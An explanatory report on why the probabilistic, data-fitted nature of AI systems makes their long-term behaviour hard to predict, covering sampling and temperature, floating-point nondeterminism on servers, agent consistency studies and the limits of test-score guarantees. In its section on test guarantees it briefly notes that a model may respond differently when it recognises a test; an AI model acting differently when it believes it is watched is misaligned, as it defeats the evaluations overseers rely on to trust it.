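# How the Probabilistic Nature of AI Systems Makes Their Long-Term Behaviour Uncertain

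## What makes an AI system probabilistic

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is probabilistic when its underlying model outputs a probability distribution over possible results, from which software usually draws one at random. For example, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude compute how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and a separate step picks one. Chance also plays a part in training, the process by which developers produce the model. Training extracts statistical regularities from data, so nobody writes down the rules that the finished system follows.

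Being probabilistic does not by itself make an AI system unpredictable in the long run. Casinos depend on chance, yet they can estimate next year's takings fairly well. The common conclusion that AI systems are unpredictable in the long run, and that nobody can guarantee how they will behave, may still be right for other reasons.

### Behaviour fitted to data

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. An old-fashioned spam filter might delete every message that contains a certain phrase, and anyone who reads its code can work out what it will do with a given message. A machine-learning model is a flexible mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by fitting the function to examples. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

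*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the fitting procedure. The examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero for a probability of 100%, about 0.7 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The program takes a small random batch of examples, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the average penalty, moves all of them slightly, and repeats this with another batch. Researchers call this stochastic gradient descent.

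Training reduces a model's average error on the examples that the developers happened to have. This average can be low even when the error on some rare kind of input is large, because rare inputs contribute little to it. The model may also later be used in situations that differ from those examples (distribution shift). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes models that generalise from examples as "never provably correct but only hypothetical". It points out that a patient wants to know how reliable her own diagnosis is, which average accuracy does not show.

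### From a text to the next token

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, and it generates text in a loop, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes step by step. Software splits the input into tokens and passes them to the model as numbers. The model applies a long series of multiplications, additions and other fixed operations to these numbers and produces one score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nothing up to this point is random, so the same input, parameters and numerical conditions produce the same scores.

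A formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that spreads or concentrates the probabilities. The exponential makes all the values positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "mat" with a score of 2, "sofa" with 1 and "treaty" with −4. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.018. They sum to 10.126, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

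| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 88.1% | 73.0% | 60.4% |
| sofa | 1 | 11.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| treaty | −4 | 0.0005% | 0.18% | 3.0% |

Halving the temperature lowers the probability of "treaty" far more than that of "sofa". The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, so halving $T$ squares it. "Mat" is about 400 times as probable as "treaty" at temperature 1 and about 160,000 times as probable at 0.5. "Treaty" turns up about once in 550 draws at temperature 1 and about once in 185,000 at 0.5. Its probability never reaches zero at any positive temperature. At temperature zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and always takes the most likely token. Deployed services can still give varying answers at that setting because of their hardware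 and serving software.

Aboulalaâ compares the draw, called sampling, to throwing a dart at a line of length 1 that is cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. At temperature 1, "mat" covers the line from 0 to 0.730, "sofa" from 0.730 to 0.998, and "treaty" from 0.998 to 1. A random number of 0.41 produces "mat", and 0.999 produces "treaty". The model adds the chosen token to the text, takes the longer text as its next input, and repeats the process. If the draw produced "sofa", the model calculates every later probability from text that includes "sofa".

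The candidates can also be actions. Hydari and Iqbal give a customer-support example with made-up scores, in which the system has a 64% probability of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a clarifying question and 2% of denying the request.

In a real vocabulary, each unlikely token has a negligible probability, but there are very many of them. Aboulalaâ puts their combined share at perhaps 3% per step. At that rate, a text of 500 tokens almost certainly contains at least one implausible token, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Most services therefore remove the least likely tokens before sampling. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.95, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. In the example, this removes "treaty".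 A probabilistic system that samples this way therefore can't produce just any token at any step. But the cutoff applies to single tokens, and a harmful or false sentence can consist entirely of likely ones.

According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports 0.6 with a threshold of 0.95. Several of the most advanced models now accept only the default setting.

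A probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often a token follows similar text, not a 70% degree of belief that the resulting statement is true, because the training penalty is based only on text and not on the world outside it. Later training on human feedback shifts the probabilities towards answers that people prefer, but the model still produces a probability distribution.

### Chance variation and uncertainty from ignorance

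Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict how it will land, and watching a thousand tosses would not help her predict the next one. This unpredictability is due to chance variation, known technically as aleatoric uncertainty, which is the difference between outcomes that remains even when the relevant probabilities are known.

Now suppose she has a coin that may be bent. After ten tosses with seven heads, its true chance of heads could reasonably lie anywhere between about 35% and 93%. After a thousand tosses with 700 heads, the range shrinks to roughly 67% to 73%. The extra tosses have reduced her epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced by learning more about the system or its circumstances. The next toss is still as unpredictable as before. The appendix to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) makes this point with a similar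 pair of coins. Learning the bias is also slow. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error of such estimates falls only with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many.

Readers cannot tell from a probability alone which kind of uncertainty it expresses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili will give each answer a 50% chance, as they would for a fair coin toss, but a dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster who is very sure one day that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day gives 20% as a best guess from poor data.

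In a language model, the randomness of sampling is the source of uncertainty that developers know best. For any given input, they can read off the probabilities to many decimal places, as with the 0.18% above. They do not know which inputs will arrive over the next year, or what probabilities the model will produce for each. Lowering the temperature does not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from ignorance rather than from sampling.

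The border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not sharp. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that what counts as "reducible" depends on what further information one allows. Two groups of data points may overlap heavily when one measures a single feature but separate cleanly when one adds a second. Even a coin toss would be predictable to an observer who knew every force acting on the coin. Sampling in a language model is a clear example, because the "random" numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes them from a starting number called the random seed. The next token is therefore unpredictable to a user, but an engineer who has the seed and controls all the other conditions can calculate it.

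### Deterministic and predictable

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and all other conditions are the same. It is predictable if an observer can say in advance, with known accuracy, what it will do. A system can have either property without the other. Determinism is a property of the system alone, whereas predictability also depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

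A pseudo-random generator is fully deterministic, yet it is designed to be unpredictable to anyone without the seed. The large neural networks inside current AI models are similarly hard to predict. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that no theory explains how billions of parameters produce the behaviour we observe, and that the only way to find out what such a network does with a set of inputs is to run it on them. This is one of the stronger arguments for unpredictability, and it does not depend on chance, since it would apply equally to a model that always chose the most likely token. The argument is limited, however, because engineers who cannot derive a network's behaviour from its parameters can still look for patterns in how it has behaved so far.

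Random processes can be very predictable in bulk. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads falls between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Similarly, if a model has a 97% probability of declining a certain kind of request, an operator who receives 10,000 such requests can expect between about 9,665 and 9,735 refusals, but can't predict which requests will get through. This calculation assumes that the responses are independent of one another and that the probability stays at 97%. If either assumption fails, the total is much less predictable, even over many requests.

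### What there is to predict, and for whom

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes predictability as a research field of its own. It starts from the observation that users seldom need to foresee a system's full behaviour. Someone who asks for a marketing speech wants wording that she could not have foreseen, but she would like to know beforehand whether the speech will be good and whether it will offend anyone. The paper calls such measurable outcomes validity indicators and defines predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate them.

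Its main illustration shows six self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One performs worse as roads become more winding, another as fog thickens, and two have failures that follow no simple pattern in either condition. A passenger can avoid the first system's failures by staying off winding roads, but has no similar way to avoid those of the two erratic systems.

The formal definition makes predictability relative to the predictor. It measures how small an average error the best method in a chosen family can achieve with a fixed amount of data and computing power. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even a perfect predictor scores 0.21 on average, and more data or computing power can't improve on that. For a system that always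 fails, a predictor can score a perfect 0. Predictability is therefore no substitute for quality, and the paper recommends balancing the two.

How well an AI system's successes and failures are predicted can depend greatly on who or what makes the prediction. The paper considers people, the system's own confidence estimates, and separate models that learn from records of past successes and failures. In one experiment, a small separate model screened data-formatting tasks before they went to versions of GPT-3. Rejecting tasks with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. People's ratings of how hard a question is were a good guide to where language models go wrong, but people made poor use of their sense of difficulty when they had to spot the errors.

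### The claim

This report examines the claim that the statistical character of AI systems makes their long-term behaviour hard to predict or guarantee. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes a version of this claim, describing current systems as "largely unpredictable for humans", which makes it difficult to guarantee that their use will turn out well. In *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025) reach a related view from the philosophy of risk. They note that with fair dice, one knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. With general-purpose AI, one may know neither, because people can put the systems to so many uses, their workings are opaque and there is little experience with them. These are all forms of ignorance, so the claim has little force unless "statistical character" covers learning from data as well as random sampling.

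It also combines claims about three different things. The narrowest claim is that nobody can predict what a system will reply to a given request. Sampling directly affects this, and the claim is often true of the reply's exact wording, though the wording may not be what matters.

Long-term behaviour means what a system does over thousands of steps or months of use, and especially how often it fails badly. Averaging over many random draws makes this behaviour easier to predict, while changing circumstances and untested inputs make it harder. A system known to fail once in a million uses is highly predictable, but it is still unacceptable to anyone who requires that it never fail.

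The last claim is about what future models will be able to do. Token sampling has almost no bearing on that. The answer depends on whether trends across past models continue, and a forecaster could get it badly wrong even if every model ran at temperature zero.

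## Why the same request can produce different behaviour

A user who sends the same request to an AI system twice may get two different results. An AI agent, which acts through tools such as a web browser or a database, may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The differences come from the random selection of tokens, tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic, and changes in the websites and tools that an agent uses.

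### Sampling, and why no output is quite impossible

At any positive temperature, the softmax formula gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, because its exponentials are always greater than zero. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it, and a product of positive numbers is also positive. So if software samples from the full distribution, any text at all could in principle follow any request, including texts that developers trained the model not to write. (Computers round extremely small numbers down to zero, so this is not quite true in practice.)

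The best-known reason for saying that nobody can guarantee what a language model will write is that sampling can produce even very improbable replies. This is valid, but it applies both to replies that a busy service will occasionally give and to replies that will almost certainly never occur. Suppose that an unwanted reply is 20 tokens long. Its first token has a probability of 0.1%, and each of the other 19 has a probability of 80% given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole reply is $0.001 \times 0.8^{19}$, or about one in 69,000, so a service that receives the request a million times should expect to give it about 14 times. If all 20 tokens had a probability of 0.1%, the reply's probability would be $10^{-60}$, and a billion draws per second since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly not have produced it. Training can lower an unwanted reply's probability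 from around one in 69,000 towards $10^{-60}$, which is low enough for any practical purpose, although such a low rate is hard to confirm by testing.

Cutting off unlikely tokens makes most conceivable replies to a request impossible. For example, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 excludes an opening token with a probability of 0.1% whenever the probabilities of the likelier tokens add up to at least 95%. Any reply that begins with the excluded token then has a probability of zero.

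But a false or harmful sentence passes the cutoff if all its tokens are likely, and rescaling then makes it more probable. At a threshold of 0.95, rescaling raises each remaining probability by up to 5.3%, and over 20 tokens these increases can multiply to a factor of 2.8. Which tokens pass also depends on the text so far. When a model spreads its probability over many continuations, many of them pass, so a token that is impossible after one request may be possible after a slightly different one. To show that a service can never give a certain reply, an engineer would have to consider every request that might lead to it.

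Temperature zero is the extreme case, since it leaves only one possible token at each step. For a given request, an unwanted reply is then either certain or impossible. This removes the risk of an unlucky draw, but not the uncertainty about which requests lead to the unwanted reply.

Engineers can also make sampling repeatable by reusing the same random seed. Yet *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can return different texts for the same prompt even when the seed and all the sampling settings are fixed.

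### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers usually store the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first, then adding 0.1, gives 0.1.

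For a smaller example, imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it works from left to right, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens with the next two fours, so the total is 1000. Now suppose that two processors each add one pair. One of them adds 1000 and 4 and rounds to 1000, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Together they have 1008, which rounds to 1010. (The exact answer is 1012.)

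In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines argued that parallel processing does not cause this effect in the way many engineers thought. The engineers' explanation was that graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, carry out many additions at once and add the partial results in whatever order they are ready, so totals vary at random. But multiplying the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculations a language model uses to generate text typically include no step in which the finishing order matters.

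The order of the additions changes because of other users' requests. Servers process requests from several users in batches, which makes better use of the hardware. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up the additions according to that size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. When the row arrives alone, two units of the chip share the work and calculate $(a+b)+(c+d)$. When four rows arrive together, each unit handles complete rows and adds $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. In the example above, this is the difference between 1010 and 1000.

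No information passes between users' requests, and the server is deterministic in the sense that it would give identical results if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches. But a user cannot see or control what others send, so the variation looks random to her. Thinking Machines considers this the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers at temperature zero, and the same problem arises on other kinds of chip.

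The company measured the effect with a version of Qwen3, a large open model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the middle of a sentence about where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

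Replies to the same request typically diverge late, because rounding usually shifts the scores very slightly. At temperature zero, it changes the output only where the two best tokens are almost tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a server that was handling other requests. Each reply was 512 tokens long. In most cases the two replies matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. Once a single token differed, however, the texts drifted apart almost immediately, because the model calculates each token from the ones before it.

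Repeating a request sometimes changes a model's score on a task as well as its wording. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research on hosted models that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores on a task across repeated runs with supposedly deterministic settings.

Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. The fix makes the software slower, because it can no longer divide up the work in whatever way is fastest. In a test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

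Later measurements show a larger slowdown. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling eleven simultaneous requests normally produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method and output fell to 415 tokens per second, a loss of about 56%. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74%. Both groups propose faster methods. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recheck short stretches of it with a fixed order of additions, and redo whatever doesn't match; more than half of requests need no correction. Zhao and colleagues pad the batches with dummy entries during generation to keep their size constant, which raised output by 15% to 324% compared with the original fix.

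The popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer a deterministic mode. According to Gond and colleagues, operators use such modes mostly for debugging and verification, perhaps because they are slower. Variation in a language model's answers at temperature zero is therefore avoidable, but operators accept it in exchange for speed.

### Agents in changing surroundings

An agent's behaviour can also vary because the output of its tools becomes part of the text from which the model calculates its next step. Even a deterministic model may act differently if a search engine ranks its results in a new order or a web page takes too long to load. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes a customer-service agent that queries a flight database. On Monday the database lists the departure time first. After an update on Tuesday, it lists the airline first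 and formats dates differently. The flights are the same, but an agent that relied on the order of the fields may now read the wrong one.

Researchers at Princeton University tested how much agents vary in practice. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the live web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests in a simulated booking system. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times.

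They measured the consistency of the outcomes with this formula:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded at task $t$. A task counts as 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Agents with the same accuracy can therefore have different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of the tasks scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task also has an accuracy of 60%, but it would score close to 0.04 if the researchers ran each task many times. With only five runs, scores tend to be somewhat too high, since even an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average.

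Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score, which averages an agent's consistency, its ability to cope with faults and rewording, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most of the improvement in reliability came from agents judging their own chances of success more accurately, and consistency improved little.

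Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more between runs, but they didn't test this explanation. The way consistency is calculated may also contribute, because a weak model that fails a task five times out of five gets the maximum consistency score on that task. A better model that solves the same task in half of its attempts is 50 percentage points more accurate, but its consistency score is close to zero. Consistency may therefore lag behind accuracy partly because models solve some tasks only some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model that solved every task every time would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from that.

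The study can't show which source of variation matters most. The researchers set the temperature to zero to eliminate variation from sampling. However, providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, so those models ran at their default settings. The researchers classed six of the 15 models as reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sampling may have caused some of the variation in these six models' results, and on GAIA, changes to the live web could have affected every model. The consistency figures in an earlier preprint may also differ, because readers found a mistake in their calculation.

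### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ runs succeed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

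For an agent with a 90% success rate on every task, they come to the following:

| Number of runs ($k$) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 99.99999999% | 34.9% |

The same agent can score almost perfectly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and poorly on pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. An airline needs pass^k if it wants its agent to correctly handle ten customers with the same problem.

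The table depends on the assumption that every task is equally hard. If an agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, both measures stay at 90% however many times the agent runs. The operator can find the failing task and give it to someone else.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They used OSWorld, a collection of several hundred tasks in ordinary office programs, browsers and system settings. One strong agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others.

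This is still much more regular than independent chance would produce. In another part of the study, the same agent succeeded in 57.6% of its runs. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 0.4% of them ten times in a row and nearly all of them at least once. Much of its success or failure must therefore depend on the task, so its past results on a task predict its next attempt far better than its average success rate does.

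### What causes the variation in computer-use agents

To find out how much of the variation comes from chance inside the model, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sources of that chance from three smaller models. They set the temperature to zero and used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. The table shows each model's success rate in single runs and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs.

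| Model | With sampling: single runs | With sampling: three out of three | Deterministic: single runs | Deterministic: three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |

The last two columns still differ by 8 to 13 percentage points, so the whole process had not become repeatable. If it had, a task solved once would be solved every time, and the columns would be equal. Compared with sampling, the gap shrank by only about a fifth for OpenCUA and UI-TARS, and it grew for Qwen. If the deterministic software worked as intended, the remaining variation must have come from outside the model. For example, a window that opens a moment later changes the screenshot the agent receives as input.

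Qwen also solved fewer tasks overall without sampling, while the other two solved more. The researchers suspect that some randomness helps an agent adapt when something small goes wrong. The mixed results don't settle this, but they show that lowering randomness doesn't always make an agent more reliable.

A further experiment changed details of the desktop that should not have mattered, such as the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position and time zone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs when the desktop stayed the same, but only 55.7% when two of the three runs used altered desktops. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be due to chance given the number of tasks, and Kimi K2.5's score hardly changed.

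Unclear instructions had a larger effect. One task is to make Times New Roman the default font. This could mean the default for the open document or for all future documents, and only the latter counts as correct. An agent that picks one reading in one run and the other in the next will succeed only some of the time. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the test required, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. These gains probably overstate what a careful user could achieve, because the researchers drew on the grading scripts and so also told the agents about requirements that no ordinary reader of the instructions would have guessed.

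Agents also behave differently from run to run because they choose different plans. The researchers compared earlier successful and failed runs of each task, derived a plan from them and gave it to the agent for its next attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of the tasks in all three attempts, up from 57.6% with clear instructions alone. Kimi improved from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. When the agent made a plan without any experience of the task, it did little or no better than with ordinary sampling.

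These numbers make it unlikely that random draws and rounding are the whole explanation. They can't be used to rank the causes, because the tests of determinism used small models and the tests of instructions and plans used much stronger ones.

### What full determinism would settle

If every service fixed its random seeds and the order of its additions, the same model would always return the same output for the same input, provided that nothing else changed. Zhao and colleagues state this condition for their own system, which isn't guaranteed to give identical results on a different type of chip, with a different version of the software or number format, or when a different number of processors share the model. Operators change these things over months of use, so even a deterministic service might answer an old request differently after an update.

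Determinism would still be valuable. Engineers could replay a failure until they found its cause, and an auditor could check whether a recorded answer came from a given model. Testers would need only one run per input. But to replay an agent's work, engineers would also need a record of every web page, screenshot and tool response, because these are all inputs.

Even if a model were deterministic, its response to an untried input would remain unknown. A deterministic model is equivalent to a table with exactly one output for each input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table would need $10^{100}$ entries just for requests 20 tokens long. Most of these requests are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to test. A tester can look up any entry by running the model, and that entry will stay the same, but it helps predict other entries only to the extent that similar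 requests produce similar outputs.

Determinism can hide a problem from a tester who relies on a single request. If a model has a 1% probability of giving a dangerous answer, a thousand sampled runs will almost certainly produce at least one. At temperature zero, the same model may give the safe answer all thousand times. A small change in the wording might still lead it to give the dangerous answer, just as a rounding error changed "Queens, New York" to "New York City".

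Rabanser and colleagues tested how much wording matters by having a language model rephrase each task in five ways that kept its meaning but added the typos, abbreviations and asides of real users. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rephrased versions begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" On τ-bench, most of the leading models did almost as well with the rephrased tasks. On GAIA, several models became markedly less accurate, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever they could. They think a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to an entirely different web search. Deterministic software would make the result for each wording repeatable, but a user with a new wording would still have to run the agent to find out whether it works.

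## What training on data leaves undetermined

Developers can test a model on only a sample of cases, and they infer from the results how it will do on the rest. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, specifies when this inference is sound. A good test gives a guarantee about a model's average error on cases like those in the test, but not about how the model handles other cases. Two models with equal scores can handle those other cases very differently.

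### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and tests it on $n$ fresh cases, marking each answer right or wrong. Let $\hat{r}$ be the share of wrong answers in the test, and $r$ the true error rate, which she would find if she could test endlessly many cases of the same kind. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

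$$P(|\hat{r}-r|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for the margin gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. For 10,000 cases this is $\sqrt{3.689/20{,}000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model gets 300 of the 10,000 cases wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 1.6% and 4.4%. A million cases would narrow the margin to 0.14 points.

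The formula does not depend on the model's size or inner workings, so it applies equally to a hand-written rule and to a neural network that nobody understands. Learned systems can therefore have a guarantee, but only under certain conditions.

The developer must choose the model before she sees the test results. If she tries 100 models on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, that model may have scored highest partly by luck, and the margin that covers all 100 grows to 2.0 points. The cases must also be independent. If 10,000 medical scans come from only 50 patients, the model may get nearly all of one patient's scans right and nearly all of another's wrong. The test may then be little more precise than one with 50 independent cases, for which the margin is 19 points.

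The hardest condition to meet is that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an ordinary test as a kind of contract that covers only a model's overall performance on cases from that distribution. The test can't show whether the condition will hold, because that depends on how people use the model later. The condition can also fail if the model responds differently when it recognises a test.

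### When the cases change

Suppose a customer-service model has an error rate of 2% on routine requests and 40% on unusual ones. When the company tests it, 95% of the requests are routine, so the overall error rate is 3.9%. Then the company launches a new product, and half of all requests become unusual. The error rate rises to 21%, although the model is the same and the test result was correct.

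A developer who foresees this kind of distribution shift can prepare for it by measuring the two error rates separately and recalculating the average for the new mix. She can't do this for kinds of request that the test left out. Unless she assumes something about how they resemble the old ones, the test result is compatible with any error rate on them from 0% to 100%. She can still put an upper limit on the overall error rate if she knows how common they will be. If new kinds of request make up at most 2% of the total and the rest keep their old mix, the overall error rate can't exceed 5.8%, even if the model gets every new one wrong.

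Sometimes the shift removes a clue the model relied on. D'Amour and colleagues describe an image model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the marks helped predict the diagnosis in the collected photographs. The marks would be missing if a clinic used the model to make that first judgement.

Even without any shift, the average of 3.9% in the example is too high for a customer with a routine request and far too low for one with an unusual request. The score also doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance can make conflicting predictions for the same patient. A patient's diagnosis may therefore depend on which of several equally good models the hospital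 uses.

### Equal scores, different models

The equation $x + y = 10$ has many solutions, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, which give different values of $x - y$. Similarly, many different settings of a large network's parameters can fit the same training examples. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the training and test data but behave differently elsewhere. The random seed sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples, so it influences which of these models training produces.

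With underspecification, the data don't favour any one solution, so two models trained by the same procedure can have different faults. In the surgical ink case, by contrast, the data favoured the wrong clue, so one would expect every model trained on them to rely on it.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, and fine-tuned each one (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to decide whether one sentence implies another. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final layer. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

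The researchers then used sentences designed to expose a shortcut, which is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that uses the shortcut will answer that it does. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on pairs like this, but the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, a spread that the standard scores had not shown.

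The copies also differed in which examples they got right on the standard test, though their average scores were similar. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526. On the remaining 28%, some were right and others wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues showed that the problem was widespread. They trained sets of models that differed only in random choices, confirmed that their ordinary test scores were nearly equal, and then gave them stress tests of behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy on each test, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

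| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7 points) | 51.5% (1.5 points) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

On the distorted images, the copies' scores varied up to 24 times as much as on ordinary photographs, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on distorted ones. But the distortion mattered more than the seed. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by about 56 points on average, far more than the difference between a lucky copy and an unlucky one. For McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, by contrast, the random choices determined whether a model failed completely or did better than chance.

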